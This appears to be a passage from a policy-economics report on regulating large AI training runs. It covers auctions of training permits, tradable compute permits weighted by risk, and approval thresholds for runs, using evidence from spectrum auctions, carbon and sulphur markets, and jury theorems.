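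A newcomer would need a discount of more than two-thirds to win. With a 25% discount, it can bid $8 billion, and the monopolist still wins but pays more. The model fits AI best if one lab is far ahead. When several labs are close together, each benefits if another keeps a newcomer out, but they also bid against one another.

### Evidence from spectrum auctions

Governments have auctioned radio frequencies to mobile operators for decades, and the United States held more than 70 spectrum auctions between 1994 and 2011. Spectrum is scarce, operators cannot compete without it, and a few large companies usually dominate the bidding, as would probably happen with training permits.

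Ershov and Salant (2025), in *Auctions and Mobile Market Competition*, studied sales of 4G spectrum in 23 European countries. They compared countries that had held an auction with those that had not yet, assuming that the timing was largely accidental. After auctions of frequencies below 1 GHz, which travel far and penetrate buildings, the market became more concentrated. In countries with evenly matched operators, the usual concentration index (the sum of squared market shares, where a monopoly scores 10,000) rose by about 119 points. Where the market was already lopsided, revenue per customer rose by about 5% and coverage did not clearly improve. Auctions of the more plentiful higher frequencies did not increase concentration.

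The changes were modest, at 4–6% of the average level of concentration. The contrast still matters for permits, because a cap would make large training runs scarce and a developer without a permit might fall behind for good. Permits would therefore be more like the low frequencies, for which established operators have the most reason to bid high.

Many governments try to counter this. Cullen International's *Many regulators use spectrum awards to enhance competition* (2021) found that 12 of 21 European countries had helped newcomers in at least one recent award, for example by reserving part of the spectrum or limiting how much established operators could buy. The table shows the results of some of these measures, according to Cramton and colleagues, Ershov and Salant, the journal Intermedia and Competition Policy International's *Czech Republic spectrum auction rules fail to produce new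 competition*.

| Auction | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 3G | Five licences, one per bidder, one reserved for a newcomer | Five operators instead of four |
| Germany and Austria, 3G | Limit on what each bidder could buy | Six licence holders in each country, of which four survived |
| Canada, 2008 | Three blocks reserved for newcomers | Five significant newcomers; five years later one had built nothing, one was in bankruptcy administration and one was nearly insolvent |
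| Netherlands, 2012 | Part of the 800 MHz band reserved | An established operator later bought the winner |
| Czech Republic, 4G | Spectrum reserved for a newcomer | Two newcomers took part and won nothing |

The most costly failure occurred when licences were reserved for bidders who had little to lose. In the 1990s the US Federal Communications Commission reserved a block of licences for companies with less than $125 million in annual revenue and less than $500 million in assets. Winners had to pay 10% at once and the rest over ten years. The three highest bidders went bankrupt and the fourth missed its first payment. These four had made about three-quarters of the $10 billion in bids. The largest bidder, NextWave, had bid $4.2 billion, and in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not take back its licences for missed payments during the bankruptcy. Most of the block went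 unused for almost ten years.

Because winners paid for their licences in instalments, they could keep the profit if the market boomed, or go bankrupt if it didn't and leave the government with most of the loss. A government selling training permits should require full payment before the run starts, and state in law that a permit lapses if its holder goes bankrupt.

Established companies can also bid through others. *The Effect of Incumbent Bidding in Set-Aside Auctions* examines a later American sale in which an established operator used the company Alaska Native to bid for licences reserved for others, and so won more licences at lower prices. A leading lab could finance a start-up's bid in return for use of the model the start-up trains. The regulator would have to check such contracts as well as who owns each bidder.

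Offering more licences than there are established operators also makes entry more likely, according to *Spectrum licensing, policy instruments and market entry*. Extra spectrum licences can help competition and do little harm, but each extra training permit allows another dangerous run. If five labs dominate the field, a government that wants to give a sixth a chance must either issue a sixth permit or reserve one of five for a newcomer and turn an established lab away. Reserving a permit makes sense only if some newcomer can carry out a large run safely, which the government must judge before it sees the bids.

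## Letting permits be traded

An auction settles who holds the permits on the day of the sale. If one lab cancels its run months later and another wants a second one, trading lets the first lab sell its permit to the other without a new decision from officials. Economists call a cap with tradable permits cap-and-trade, and governments use it mainly to limit pollution. In *Regulatory Trading* (2023), Weisbach finds only isolated examples outside environmental and resource law, such as taxi licences, airport landing slots and liquor licences.

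### From the cap to surrender

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains how permit trading works in *How Do Emissions Trading Programs Work?*. The regulator caps total pollution and issues permits that add up to the cap. Companies may use their permits, sell them or save them for later. They measure their emissions, and at the end of each period they surrender enough permits to cover them. In the agency's acid rain programme, a permit covers one ton of sulphur dioxide. A company that is a ton short gives up a permit from a future period and pays a fine.

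A training permit might cover 10^25 FLOP, so a lab would surrender ten for a run of 10^26. It should surrender them before the run starts, because it can't undo a dangerous run the way a power company that emits an excess ton can make up for it the next year.

The government can auction the permits at the start or give them away. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, set out two common formulas for giving them away. One uses past emissions:

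permits = γ × past use

where γ is a fraction that the regulator lowers over time. If γ is 0.5, a lab that used 10^27 FLOP last year receives permits for 5 × 10^26. A newcomer receives nothing, and a lab that sees the scheme coming has a reason to train more beforehand. The other formula uses a benchmark:

permits = output × benchmark × adjustment

For a steel mill, output is tons of steel and the benchmark is the carbon allowed per ton. A mill that emits less per ton than the benchmark has permits to sell. The adjustment is normally 1, but the regulator can raise or lower it for particular companies. Training has no obvious equivalent of a ton of steel. If the regulator counted models, labs would produce many trivial ones, and if it measured capability, it would reward labs for the capability gains the cap is meant to restrain.

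Saving permits is also riskier with training than with pollution. The EPA finds that saving permits often leads companies to cut emissions early, which is welcome because a ton emitted later usually does no more harm than a ton emitted now. But a saved training permit allows a more powerful run later, because better algorithms have historically made the same compute about three times as effective each year. Saved permits can also accumulate. If a government issues ten a year and labs save half of them for two years, they can carry out 20 runs in the third year. A regulator could let permits expire, or cut the compute they cover by two-thirds for each year a lab holds them.

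### Where the permits end up

In 1972 the economist David Montgomery proved that a competitive permit market meets a cap at the lowest total cost, no matter how the government first distributes the permits. That distribution affects only who gets the money. The four labs from the auction example illustrate both this result and a problem with it. A permit is worth $9.5 billion to A, $8.5 billion to B, $7 billion to C and $5.5 billion to D.

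Suppose the government gives the two permits to C and D because independent evaluators consider their runs the safest. A and B each offer $8 billion for a permit, and C and D accept. All four labs are better off, by $5.5 billion in total. If the government had given the permits to A and D instead, D would have sold to B, and A and B would still have been the labs that train.

By the evaluators' estimates, the sale raises the chance of at least one disaster from 10% to 19%. It also adds $45 billion to the expected harm to other people, about eight times what the labs gain. The trade undoes a careful allocation. The government can prevent this only by requiring buyers to qualify too. If it admits only labs whose evaluated risk is below 7%, C and D can sell only to each other, so the permits stay with them.

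In this simple form, Montgomery's result holds only if using a permit does the same harm whoever holds it. Montgomery also considered pollution whose harm depends on its source, such as smoke that drifts over a city from one factory and out to sea from another. He defined permits for this case by the pollution that reaches each place, so a factory upwind of the city needs more permits per ton. The equivalent for training would be a permit measured in risk instead of FLOP. A regulator can use wind records to work out where smoke goes, but has much weaker evidence about which lab's run is more dangerous.

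### When one company can move the price

Montgomery also assumed that no trader is large enough to influence the price. That is unlikely to be true with five or six leading labs. Robert Hahn showed in 1984 that if one company can move the price, the first allocation affects the cost as well as who gets the money. The market reaches the lowest cost only if that company starts with exactly as many permits as it will use. If it starts with more, it sells too few, to keep the price up, and if it starts with fewer, it buys too few, to keep the price down.

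Suppose a leading lab holds ten permits, each worth $2 billion to it. Its rivals would pay $9 billion for one permit, $8 billion each for two, and $1 billion less per permit for each additional one sold. In a competitive market, the lab would sell eight at $2 billion each. It does better by selling four at $6 billion each, which earns it $16 billion more than using those four itself.

The lab may also want to hurt its competitors. The economists Walter Misiolek and Harold Elder analysed this case in 1989. The lab sells only two permits if each run by a rival would cost it $4 billion in lost business, and none if each would cost it $8 billion. Hoarding permits can therefore be cheaper for a rich developer than competing. The public gains some safety if the hoarded permits go unused, but loses the competition that trade was supposed to allow.

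Airports try to prevent hoarding by making airlines use their landing slots or lose them. But in the winter of 2021–22, when the pandemic had reduced demand, Lufthansa said it would operate 18,000 unnecessary flights to keep its slots. A similar rule for training would encourage labs to do large runs they did not need. Limiting how many permits one developer may hold, counting its subsidiaries and partners, avoids this problem, but it also stops an efficient lab from expanding.

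### Charging riskier runs more permits

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a market in which riskier runs need more permits. The World Economic Forum published the proposal in February 2026. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of capability to decide which runs are high-stakes, then cap the compute available for them. Independent evaluations would inform a risk multiplier for each developer:

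permits needed = compute × risk multiplier

A run of 4 units needs 6 permits at a multiplier of 1.5 and 3 at 0.75. If a permit costs $1 billion, a developer that lowers its multiplier from 1.5 to 1 saves $2 billion on the run. The saving gives it a reason to spend on safety even if it doesn't believe in the danger or has too few assets to fear being sued.

Christoph gives no values for the multiplier, but the choice matters a great deal, because the cap applies to permits and not directly to compute:

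total compute = number of permits / average multiplier

where the average gives larger runs more weight. If the regulator issues 100 permits and the average multiplier is 0.8, developers can use 125 units of compute. At 1.5 they can use only 67. A regulator that wants the cap to be a firm limit on compute must therefore never set a multiplier below 1. Safe developers would then pay the normal rate and others a surcharge.

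Alternatively, the regulator could define the permits in units of risk, as Montgomery's approach suggests. Suppose each permit stands for 4 percentage points of evaluated risk, and the government issues 2.5 of them, enough for C and D.

| Lab | Evaluated risk | Permits needed for one run | Value of the run to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 3 | $9.5 billion |
| B | 8% | 2 | $8.5 billion |
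| C | 4% | 1 | $7 billion |
| D | 6% | 1.5 | $5.5 billion |

A can't train, because it needs more permits than exist. B needs two, so it would have to buy the permits held by C and D. Their runs are worth $12.5 billion together, and B would pay at most $8.5 billion. So the permits stay with the safer labs even though anyone may buy them. If the government issued three permits, B would replace D, and the combined risk would be 12 percentage points, the most that three permits allow.

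The scheme works only as well as the evaluations. If the evaluators mistakenly put B's risk at 1%, B needs only a quarter of a permit and easily outbids D for it. Developers will also spend money on whatever lowers the multiplier, whether or not it lowers the risk. Christoph compares the scheme to banking rules that require more capital for riskier loans, and those rules have failed in this way. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks needed less than half as much capital for top-rated mortgage securities as for ordinary mortgages. They bought large amounts of the securities, many of which turned out to be far riskier than their ratings implied.

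Christoph wants countries to recognise one another's audits so that developers need not repeat them. But if one country's auditors give a run a multiplier of 0.75 and another's give it 1.5, the developer will choose the more lenient country and need half as many permits. The participating countries would therefore have to agree on the tests as well as the cap. Christoph also wants to spend some of the auction revenue on evaluation and auditing in countries that have little of either, which might make agreement easier to reach.

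### Capping use and leaving training free

Bornstein and Bedi propose capping the computing power that companies use to run finished models for customers, but not the computing power used for training. They argue that a cap on compute for development would be harsh, unrealistic and damaging to research. They want to reduce emissions and help small companies and universities compete, and they cite research showing that most of AI's emissions come from use. They estimate that OpenAI uses about 10^27 FLOP a year to answer 2.5 billion prompts a day, which is close to what they say it takes to train a state-of-the-art model.

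Companies would receive their permits free, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that they would otherwise move abroad, which they call AI leakage. The benchmark is the power needed per FLOP, and output is the number of FLOP the company uses:

FLOP allowed = FLOP used × benchmark / company's own power per FLOP

A company that exactly meets the benchmark can carry on as before. One that needs 20% less power per FLOP can do 25% more FLOP or sell its spare permits, which Bornstein and Bedi hope will bring efficient start-ups an income. The scheme doesn't fix the total number of FLOP, because a company that grows receives more permits. Bornstein and Bedi expect the total to fall as companies improve and the benchmark falls, but if the benchmark and the companies' own power use per FLOP fall together, the number of FLOP allowed stays the same.

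Bornstein and Bedi also offer a proof that trading reduces computation. In their model, a company weighs better performance against a cost of *a* per FLOP, and *k* describes how quickly performance improves with compute. If a permit for one FLOP costs *b*, the best amount of compute changes as follows:

without permits: (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

with permits: (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1))

With *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, the company's use falls from 10 units to 7.1. This result doesn't depend on the number of free permits, which fits Montgomery's theorem. A company with many permits still uses less, because each one it uses is one it can't sell. However, the proof takes the price as given. If every company received permits for 10 units, all of them would want to sell, with no buyers, so the price would drop to zero and use would return to 10.

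A cap on use could encourage dangerous training, because a company could train new models on the chips it withdrew from customers. Larsen and Dean's cap on research compute would have the opposite effect. But any market for compute has a weakness, which is that high permit prices would reward labs for getting more capability out of each FLOP, making the limit less effective. In a carbon market, by contrast, the regulator wants companies to make the same steel with less carbon. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls similarly pushed the Chinese company DeepSeek to find more efficient methods.

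### Permits for chips and robots

A third proposal requires permits for building hardware. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a course of events called Plan A. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. Countries in the agreement confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and cap the production of compute and robots. Companies buy freely tradable permits to build either one, according to the passages quoted by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*.

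The generous cap lets both stocks quadruple every year, and by 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips, which could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about three minutes. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that training is instead limited by a separate ceiling on capability, which both governments raise together. This avoids the problem of the four labs, because selling a permit changes who owns a chip but not the governments' rules on what anyone may train with it.

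Even so, permits become expensive, costing around $200,000 per robot in 2032. The government pays out most of the revenue to all American adults as a Citizen's Dividend, which starts at $45,000 per person that year and reaches $1 million by 2035, according to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*. Astral Codex Ten instead gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The $45,000 figure is at least consistent with the permit price. Paying that amount to about 270 million adults would cost roughly $12 trillion, more than a third of America's current annual output, and 80 million robot permits would bring in $16 trillion. The dividend is central to the plan because few people would still earn wages. Rodriguez and Cox report, in a summary of an interview about the scenario, that only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

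Growiec and colleagues calculate that such permits affect inequality in the same way as a tax on capital that funds a basic income. The proceeds spread widely, but a small group still owns the machines. The one advantage they see over a tax is that companies pay before they build, so they have less chance to hide what they owe. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that permit revenue alone could pay for a larger welfare state, and doubts the forecast of 50% economic growth in 2032. These doubts are connected because if robots and AI turn out to be less profitable than the plan assumes, companies will bid less for permits, and the dividend will shrink just when many people depend on it.

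Tom Davidson of Forethought worries that if the agreement collapsed, AI could advance much faster than if nobody had signed it. Plan A restrains algorithms while letting compute grow, which Davidson compares to piling up dry tinder. At the permitted rate, the stock of chips would be 64 times as large after three years. To address this risk, the plan relies partly on the United States and China each being able to destroy the other's chips, as thezvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI sees the growth more favorably and praises Plan A as the most accelerationist plan yet set out in detail.

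The online critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding which uses of compute to allow. In the scenario, when American and Chinese regulators disagree about a training method, their presidents bargain and threaten until one gives way. One of the plan's authors replied, defending the choice to leave this open and offering to adopt a better structure if anyone could propose one.

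The same gap affects the first allocation between countries. A division based on existing compute would favour the United States, but one based on existing robots would favour China. Equal permits per person would give China about four times as many compute and robot permits as the United States. Montgomery's theorem doesn't settle which division to use, because it concerns only the cost of meeting the cap, and the negotiators would be arguing about who gets the money and the power.

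Cap-and-trade might eventually apply to ordinary computers too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, it is one of the plan's two options if production of consumer hardware is on course to double. The other is to redesign consumer chips so that nobody can use them to train AI.

### What happened to carbon and sulphur permits

The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005. Governments gave away nearly all the permits, based largely on companies' own forecasts, and issued about 4% more than companies needed in the first year. When the figures came out in April 2006, the price fell from about €30 to less than half that within weeks. Companies couldn't save these permits for use after 2007, so by the end of that year they were worth a few cents.

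The price recovered in the next period, but recession then cut industrial output. By 2013 companies held around 2 billion spare permits and the price had dropped below €5. This time companies could save their spare permits, so the surplus kept the price low for years. From 2019 a reserve automatically withdrew permits whenever the surplus was too large, and in 2022 the price passed €80. Christoph credits the tighter cap with the recovery and notes that emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by about 47%. Subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed to that fall.

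Over-allocation is at least as likely with training permits. Only the labs know how much compute they need, and they gain from exaggerating it if permits are free. A low price would also be harder to interpret. In a carbon market, it often means companies have found cheap ways to pollute less. In a training market, it could mean labs have learned to build the same models with less compute, so that the danger is growing while the cap appears to be working. Under Christoph's scheme, a price collapse would remove most of the reward for safety. If permits fell from $1 billion to $50 million, lowering the multiplier from 1.5 to 1 on a run of 4 units would save $100 million instead of $2 billion. A minimum price at auction would protect part of that reward.

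America's sulphur market began in 1995 and worked better at first. Power plants received most permits free, based on their past fuel use. In the first year, the plants it covered had permits for 8.7 million tons but emitted 5.3 million, and they saved the unused permits. For most of the 1990s permits cost less than $200, far below the forecasts. Sulphur emissions from American power plants fell by about two-thirds between 1990 and 2010.

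The market then collapsed because it did not account for where sulphur was emitted. Sulphur does more harm in some places than in others, and a plant could keep polluting its neighbours by buying permits from far away. In 2008 a federal court found that a new regional trading scheme did not ensure that each state stopped harming the states downwind. The EPA replaced it with limits for each state. Permits had cost about $1,600 at their peak in late 2005, but by 2012 they sold for less than $1. Current programmes, as the EPA describes them, combine trading with extra rules for particular states and plants. A training market in which buyers must qualify and no developer may hold many permits would probably also have few trades, so there would be little to gain from allowing them.

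A permit market can become less effective when people find ways to do the same activity without a permit. New York's tradable taxi licences sold for more than $1 million in 2014 but less than $200,000 four years later, because drivers for Uber and similar companies did not need one. Training permits would lose value in the same way if labs could get the results they wanted from runs just below the compute threshold.

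### Buying permits in order to retire them

If anyone may buy permits, people who think a run is too dangerous can buy a permit and retire it, which means giving it up unused. Environmental groups and law students have done this with sulphur permits, though only with a tiny fraction of the total. Retirement lets pessimists influence the number of runs, which they cannot do if only labs can bid for permits and trade them.

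Suppose an outsider wants to buy and retire one of the two permits that A and B would otherwise use. B would sell its permit for a little over $8.5 billion. The evaluators estimate that B's run would cause $36 billion of expected harm to other people, so the purchase is a bargain for those people unless the run would also bring them large benefits. Split among everyone in the world, the price would be about $1 each, and the purchase would prevent about $4 of expected harm per person. But each person does better if others pay, so a safety charity would struggle to raise the money.

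The purchase also stops the run that is less dangerous by the evaluators' estimate. A thinks a disaster is very unlikely, so it values its permit more than B does and keeps training. Stopping A's run as well would cost the outsider at least another $9.5 billion. Pessimists with limited funds can buy out only the labs that are least eager to train, and these may also be the most careful.

Permits for small amounts of compute would let people with less money take part, but influence would still depend on wealth. A billionaire who feared AI could buy permits and retire them, stopping runs that would have benefited millions of people, while the people with the most to lose from a disaster might not be able to afford a single permit. A rival lab or a foreign government could also do this to hold back a competitor while claiming to be concerned about safety.

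The regulator can't easily both allow retirement and prevent hoarding. Reissuing unused permits removes much of the reason to hoard them, but also much of the reason to retire them. If the regulator doesn't replace unused permits, a lab can shut out its rivals by buying permits and retiring them. The regulator could ban developers from retiring permits and allow only independent charities to do so, but it would have to check who funds the charities. Retirement also has a lasting effect only if the government doesn't issue extra permits to make up for it. A government that wanted 10 runs a year could respond to two retired permits by issuing 12 the following year.

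## How many approvals to require

In an auction or a permit market, a run goes ahead if a developer will pay enough for it, and people who think it too dangerous can stop it only by paying more. A vote lets them oppose it without paying. The government appoints *n* approvers, and a run may start only if at least *k* of them agree, where *k* is the approval threshold. If *k* is 1, any single approver can let a run through, and if *k* equals *n*, any single approver can block it. The calculations below assume that all the approvers want what is best for the public and disagree only about the risk.

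### When anyone can act alone

Without an approval requirement, any developer with enough chips can start a run on its own judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain that this leads to too many harmful acts, even among people who mean well, because the most optimistic party decides when any one of several can act alone. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to import a dozen or two for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

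In the model, each of *N* parties could carry out an act whose true value is *V*. Each party's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and it acts if its estimate is above zero. If *F*(*d*) is the chance that an error is below *d*, the chance that a given party mistakes a harmful act for a good one is

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

and the chance that at least one party does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is −1. One party alone would act 16% of the time. With four parties the chance that someone acts is 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

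Nobody in the model is selfish, and their estimates are too low as often as too high. The curse is therefore a separate problem from external harm, and making developers pay for all the damage they cause would not remove it. In the auction example, when the labs bore the full $500 billion themselves, only the lab with the lowest estimate of the risk still bid.

In one of the three remedies that Bostrom and colleagues suggest, the parties share their evidence and reasoning, although they may still disagree afterwards, as happened in the forecasting tournament on extinction. In another, each party corrects for the chance that it is the most optimistic, much as experienced bidders do in auctions. If the true values of possible acts follow the same bell curve as the errors, centred on zero, then with two parties, each should act only when its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only when it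 exceeds 1. This correction requires each party to know roughly how many others could act.

The third remedy is to defer to the group, even when one disagrees. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias, because height has nothing to do with optimism. A majority vote is better because it also cancels out some of the errors. With five parties and *V* at −1, it cuts the chance of a harmful act from 58% to 3%. A large group of biologists in the United States deferred to one another in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following year.

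National rules only partly solve the problem, because the country that views an act most favourably is the most likely to permit it. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that if only the cautious parties stop pursuing superintelligence, the others will continue.

The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. That defence is weak for training runs because rivalry between AI companies adds to the curse instead of offsetting it.

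Acting alone can still be valuable when a state shares a safety method. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the flipside of the curse, because if one state learns how to align AI with human intentions and publishes the method, others will probably adopt it. An approval threshold should therefore apply to training runs and not to the publication of safety research.

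### When anyone can block

If everyone must agree, the most pessimistic party decides. When an act has a value of +1 and five parties must all approve it, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is again 58%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In the early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the UN. Some vetoes serve a country's own interests, but others may reflect an honest minority view of what is good for the world.

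Most approval thresholds lie between these extremes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general formula. If each approver independently votes for a run with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* out of *n* do so is

chance of approval = Σ (*j* from *k* to *n*) [*n*! / (*j*! × (*n* − *j*)!)] × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

Each term in the sum is the chance of exactly *j* votes in favour, and the fraction in square brackets is the number of ways to choose who casts them.

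Suppose five approvers each err 20% of the time, so *p* is 0.2 for a harmful run and 0.8 for a worthwhile one. The last column of the table applies the formula to 100 proposed runs. In this invented example, ten of the runs would each do $500 billion of damage, and the other 90 would each bring $5 billion of benefits.

| Approvals required | Chance that a harmful run passes | Chance that a worthwhile run passes | Benefits minus damage, 100 proposals |
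|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 99.97% | −$2,912 billion |
| 2 | 26% | 99.3% | −$867 billion |
| 3 | 5.8% | 94% | $134 billion |
| 4 | 0.67% | 74% | $298 billion |
| 5 | 0.03% | 33% | $146 billion |

Four approvals are best here. Requiring the fifth would prevent another $32 billion of damage but sacrifice $184 billion of benefits.

### Choosing the number

The best *k* depends on how the possible losses from harmful runs compare with the possible gains from worthwhile ones:

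β = (share of runs that are harmful × loss from each) / (share that are worthwhile × gain from each)

In the example, β is (0.1 × 500) / (0.9 × 5), or about 11. An approver is four times as likely to vote for a worthwhile run as for a harmful one, so each yes vote multiplies the odds that the run is worthwhile by four, and each no vote divides them by four. A 3–2 vote in favor therefore multiplies the odds by 4, a 4–1 vote by 64, and a 5–0 vote by 1,024. A run should go ahead if the vote multiplies the odds by more than β.

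| β | Best approval threshold for five approvers |
|---|---|
| 1/4 to 4 | 3 |
| 4 to 64 | 4 |
| 64 to 1,024 | 5 |
| Above 1,024 | Allow no runs |

Sah and Stiglitz state the rule for any committee. Let *q* be the chance of a yes for a worthwhile run divided by the chance of a yes for a harmful one, and let *r* be the same ratio for a no. The best *k* satisfies

*r*^(*n* − *k*) × *q*^*k* ≥ β ≥ *r*^(*n* − *k* + 1) × *q*^(*k* − 1)

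A designer needs only a rough estimate of β. Each of the middle bands in the table spans a factor of 16, so an estimate off by a factor of ten changes the best *k* by at most one. This is useful when experts' estimates of the risk differ by about that much.

Under this rule, requiring one vote and requiring all five do equally well with these approvers if β is 1. A lower β favours one vote, and a higher β favours five. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, an earlier paper on economic projects, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) judged the conditions that favour letting any one unit approve to be the more plausible. That may be right for ordinary investments, where a bad project loses little more than its cost, but a large training run could do far more damage.

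Adding approvers can reduce both kinds of error. If nine approvers are as accurate as the original five and six must agree, a harmful run passes 0.3% of the time and a worthwhile one 91% of the time, both better than when four of five must agree. When approvers err equally often in both directions, the best number of approvals to require rises by about one for every two approvers added.

This improvement follows from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. In the example, one approver is right 80% of the time, a majority of five 94% and a majority of nine 98%. By contrast, the most optimistic estimate in a group gets further from the truth as the group grows, which is why the unilateralist's curse is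 worse in larger groups.

Requiring more approvals also takes more experts, who are scarce. If all five approvers must agree, they can review a run one after another and stop at the first refusal. By Sah and Stiglitz's formula, a harmful run then takes 1.25 reviews on average and a worthwhile one 3.4, instead of five reviews each. However, runs that pass wait longer than they would if all five approvers reviewed them at the same time.

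### When approvers make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that approvers err independently. They probably don't if they all rely on the same tests, the same information from the developer and experts with the same training. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors and many expert panels judge a shared body of evidence and have no separate access to the truth. If that evidence is misleading, adding members does not help.

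Suppose all five approvers use the same tests, which mislead all of them 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, each approver independently misreads the tests 11% of the time. Each still errs about 20% of the time overall, so each appears as reliable as before.

| Approvals required | Harmful run passes | Worthwhile run passes | Benefits minus damage, 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 89% | −$152 billion |
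| 4 | 10.1% | 81% | −$138 billion |
| 5 | 10.0% | 50% | −$275 billion |

A single approver would let through 20% of harmful runs. Requiring five approvers to agree would cut that to 10%, but would also block half of the worthwhile runs. If the approvers' errors were independent, the same rule would let through only 0.03% of harmful runs. Every approval threshold now does more harm than good, so the government would do better to refuse every run until it has better tests.

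A second set of tests can change that. If two of the five approvers use different tests, which also mislead 10% of the time but independently of the first set, a four-vote rule lets through 3.3% of harmful runs and 73% of worthwhile ones. The balance then becomes a gain of $166 billion. Hiring more approvers to read the original tests could not achieve this, because it would still leave at least a 10% chance of passing a harmful run.

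The same limit appears in a modern version of the jury theorem that allows for common causes of error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, as the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the chance that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the chance that it points neither way. In the example, that limit is 90%.

Discussion among approvers makes their opinions more alike, but it also gives each of them more evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can be expected to improve judgement overall, despite the danger that one confident member sways the rest. Approvers could record their own estimates before they meet, so that the government can see how much they disagreed at the start.

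### When approvers vote strategically

Approvers who all want the right outcome may still vote against their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that this can undermine unanimous juries. Their argument applies equally to a panel that must agree before a training run starts. Suppose half of all proposed runs are harmful and the two errors cost the same, so that β is 1. All five approvers must agree, and one of them has test results suggesting that the run is harmful. That approver can reason as follows:

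1. If anyone else votes no, the run stops whatever I do, so my vote matters only if the other four all vote yes.
2. If they vote honestly, all four must have seen good signs.
3. Four good signs and my one bad sign make the run 64 times as likely to be worthwhile as harmful.
4. I should therefore vote yes.

This reasoning assumes that the others vote honestly. If everyone followed it, they would approve every run, and a yes would no longer be evidence of anything. In the equilibrium that Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe, jurors ignore their own evidence only part of the time, just often enough that neither vote seems better to them. With the figures above, approvers who see a bad sign vote yes 56% of the time. A harmful run then has an 11% chance of passing, compared with 0.03% under honest voting, and a worthwhile run has a 63% chance.

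A simple majority does better on both counts, at 5.8% and 94%. Under majority rule, a vote changes the outcome only when the other four are split two against two, so each approver has good reason to follow their own evidence. Enlarging a panel that must be unanimous does not help, since 13% of harmful runs pass with ten approvers.

Sah and Stiglitz had concluded a decade earlier that honest voting is rational for any *k*, provided each member is right more often than wrong. But they compared voting with one's evidence only to voting against it. They did not consider voting yes regardless of the evidence, as the strategic approvers above sometimes do.

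Unanimity fails in this example because it is the wrong rule when β is 1. If β is 200, the best approval threshold for five people is five, and an approver who sees a bad sign should vote no even if the other four saw good ones, because odds of 64 are not enough. In general, the threshold *k* that suits the stakes also makes honest voting rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that changing the voting rule suitably can restore honest voting. Approvers of training runs may, however, count harm to others less than the public does. If the true β is 200 but approvers act as though it were 1, they will again let through 11% of harmful runs.

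People do vote strategically in experiments. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three and six people who decided verdicts by majority or unanimous vote. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. Yet the groups made fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory. Strategic voting therefore seems to weaken unanimity's protection against wrong convictions, but perhaps not enough to cancel it.

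The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons why people might still vote honestly. The calculation is hard, and many voters care about saying what they think, especially in large groups, where one vote rarely matters. That last reason is less persuasive for a panel of five professionals. When the run is worthwhile and the other four vote honestly, they all approve 41% of the time, so the fifth vote is often decisive.

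Discussion before the vote may be a better safeguard. If jurors can take a preliminary vote, and a split verdict leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal, honest voting can become rational, and unanimity then outperforms every other rule. For training runs, the equivalent would be sending a disputed run back for more tests. But *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) reports that Feddersen suspected unanimity encourages less discussion than people had thought.

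Approvers could also have a way to express doubt without blocking the run. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, found that majority rule with veto power is better than the unanimity rules in common use. Under this rule, a proposal passes if a majority supports it and nobody vetoes it. An approver with a slightly worrying test result can vote no, and one with proof that the model's security has failed can veto. The panel then learns more from the votes than it would if every no were a veto.

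### When one mistake could be a catastrophe

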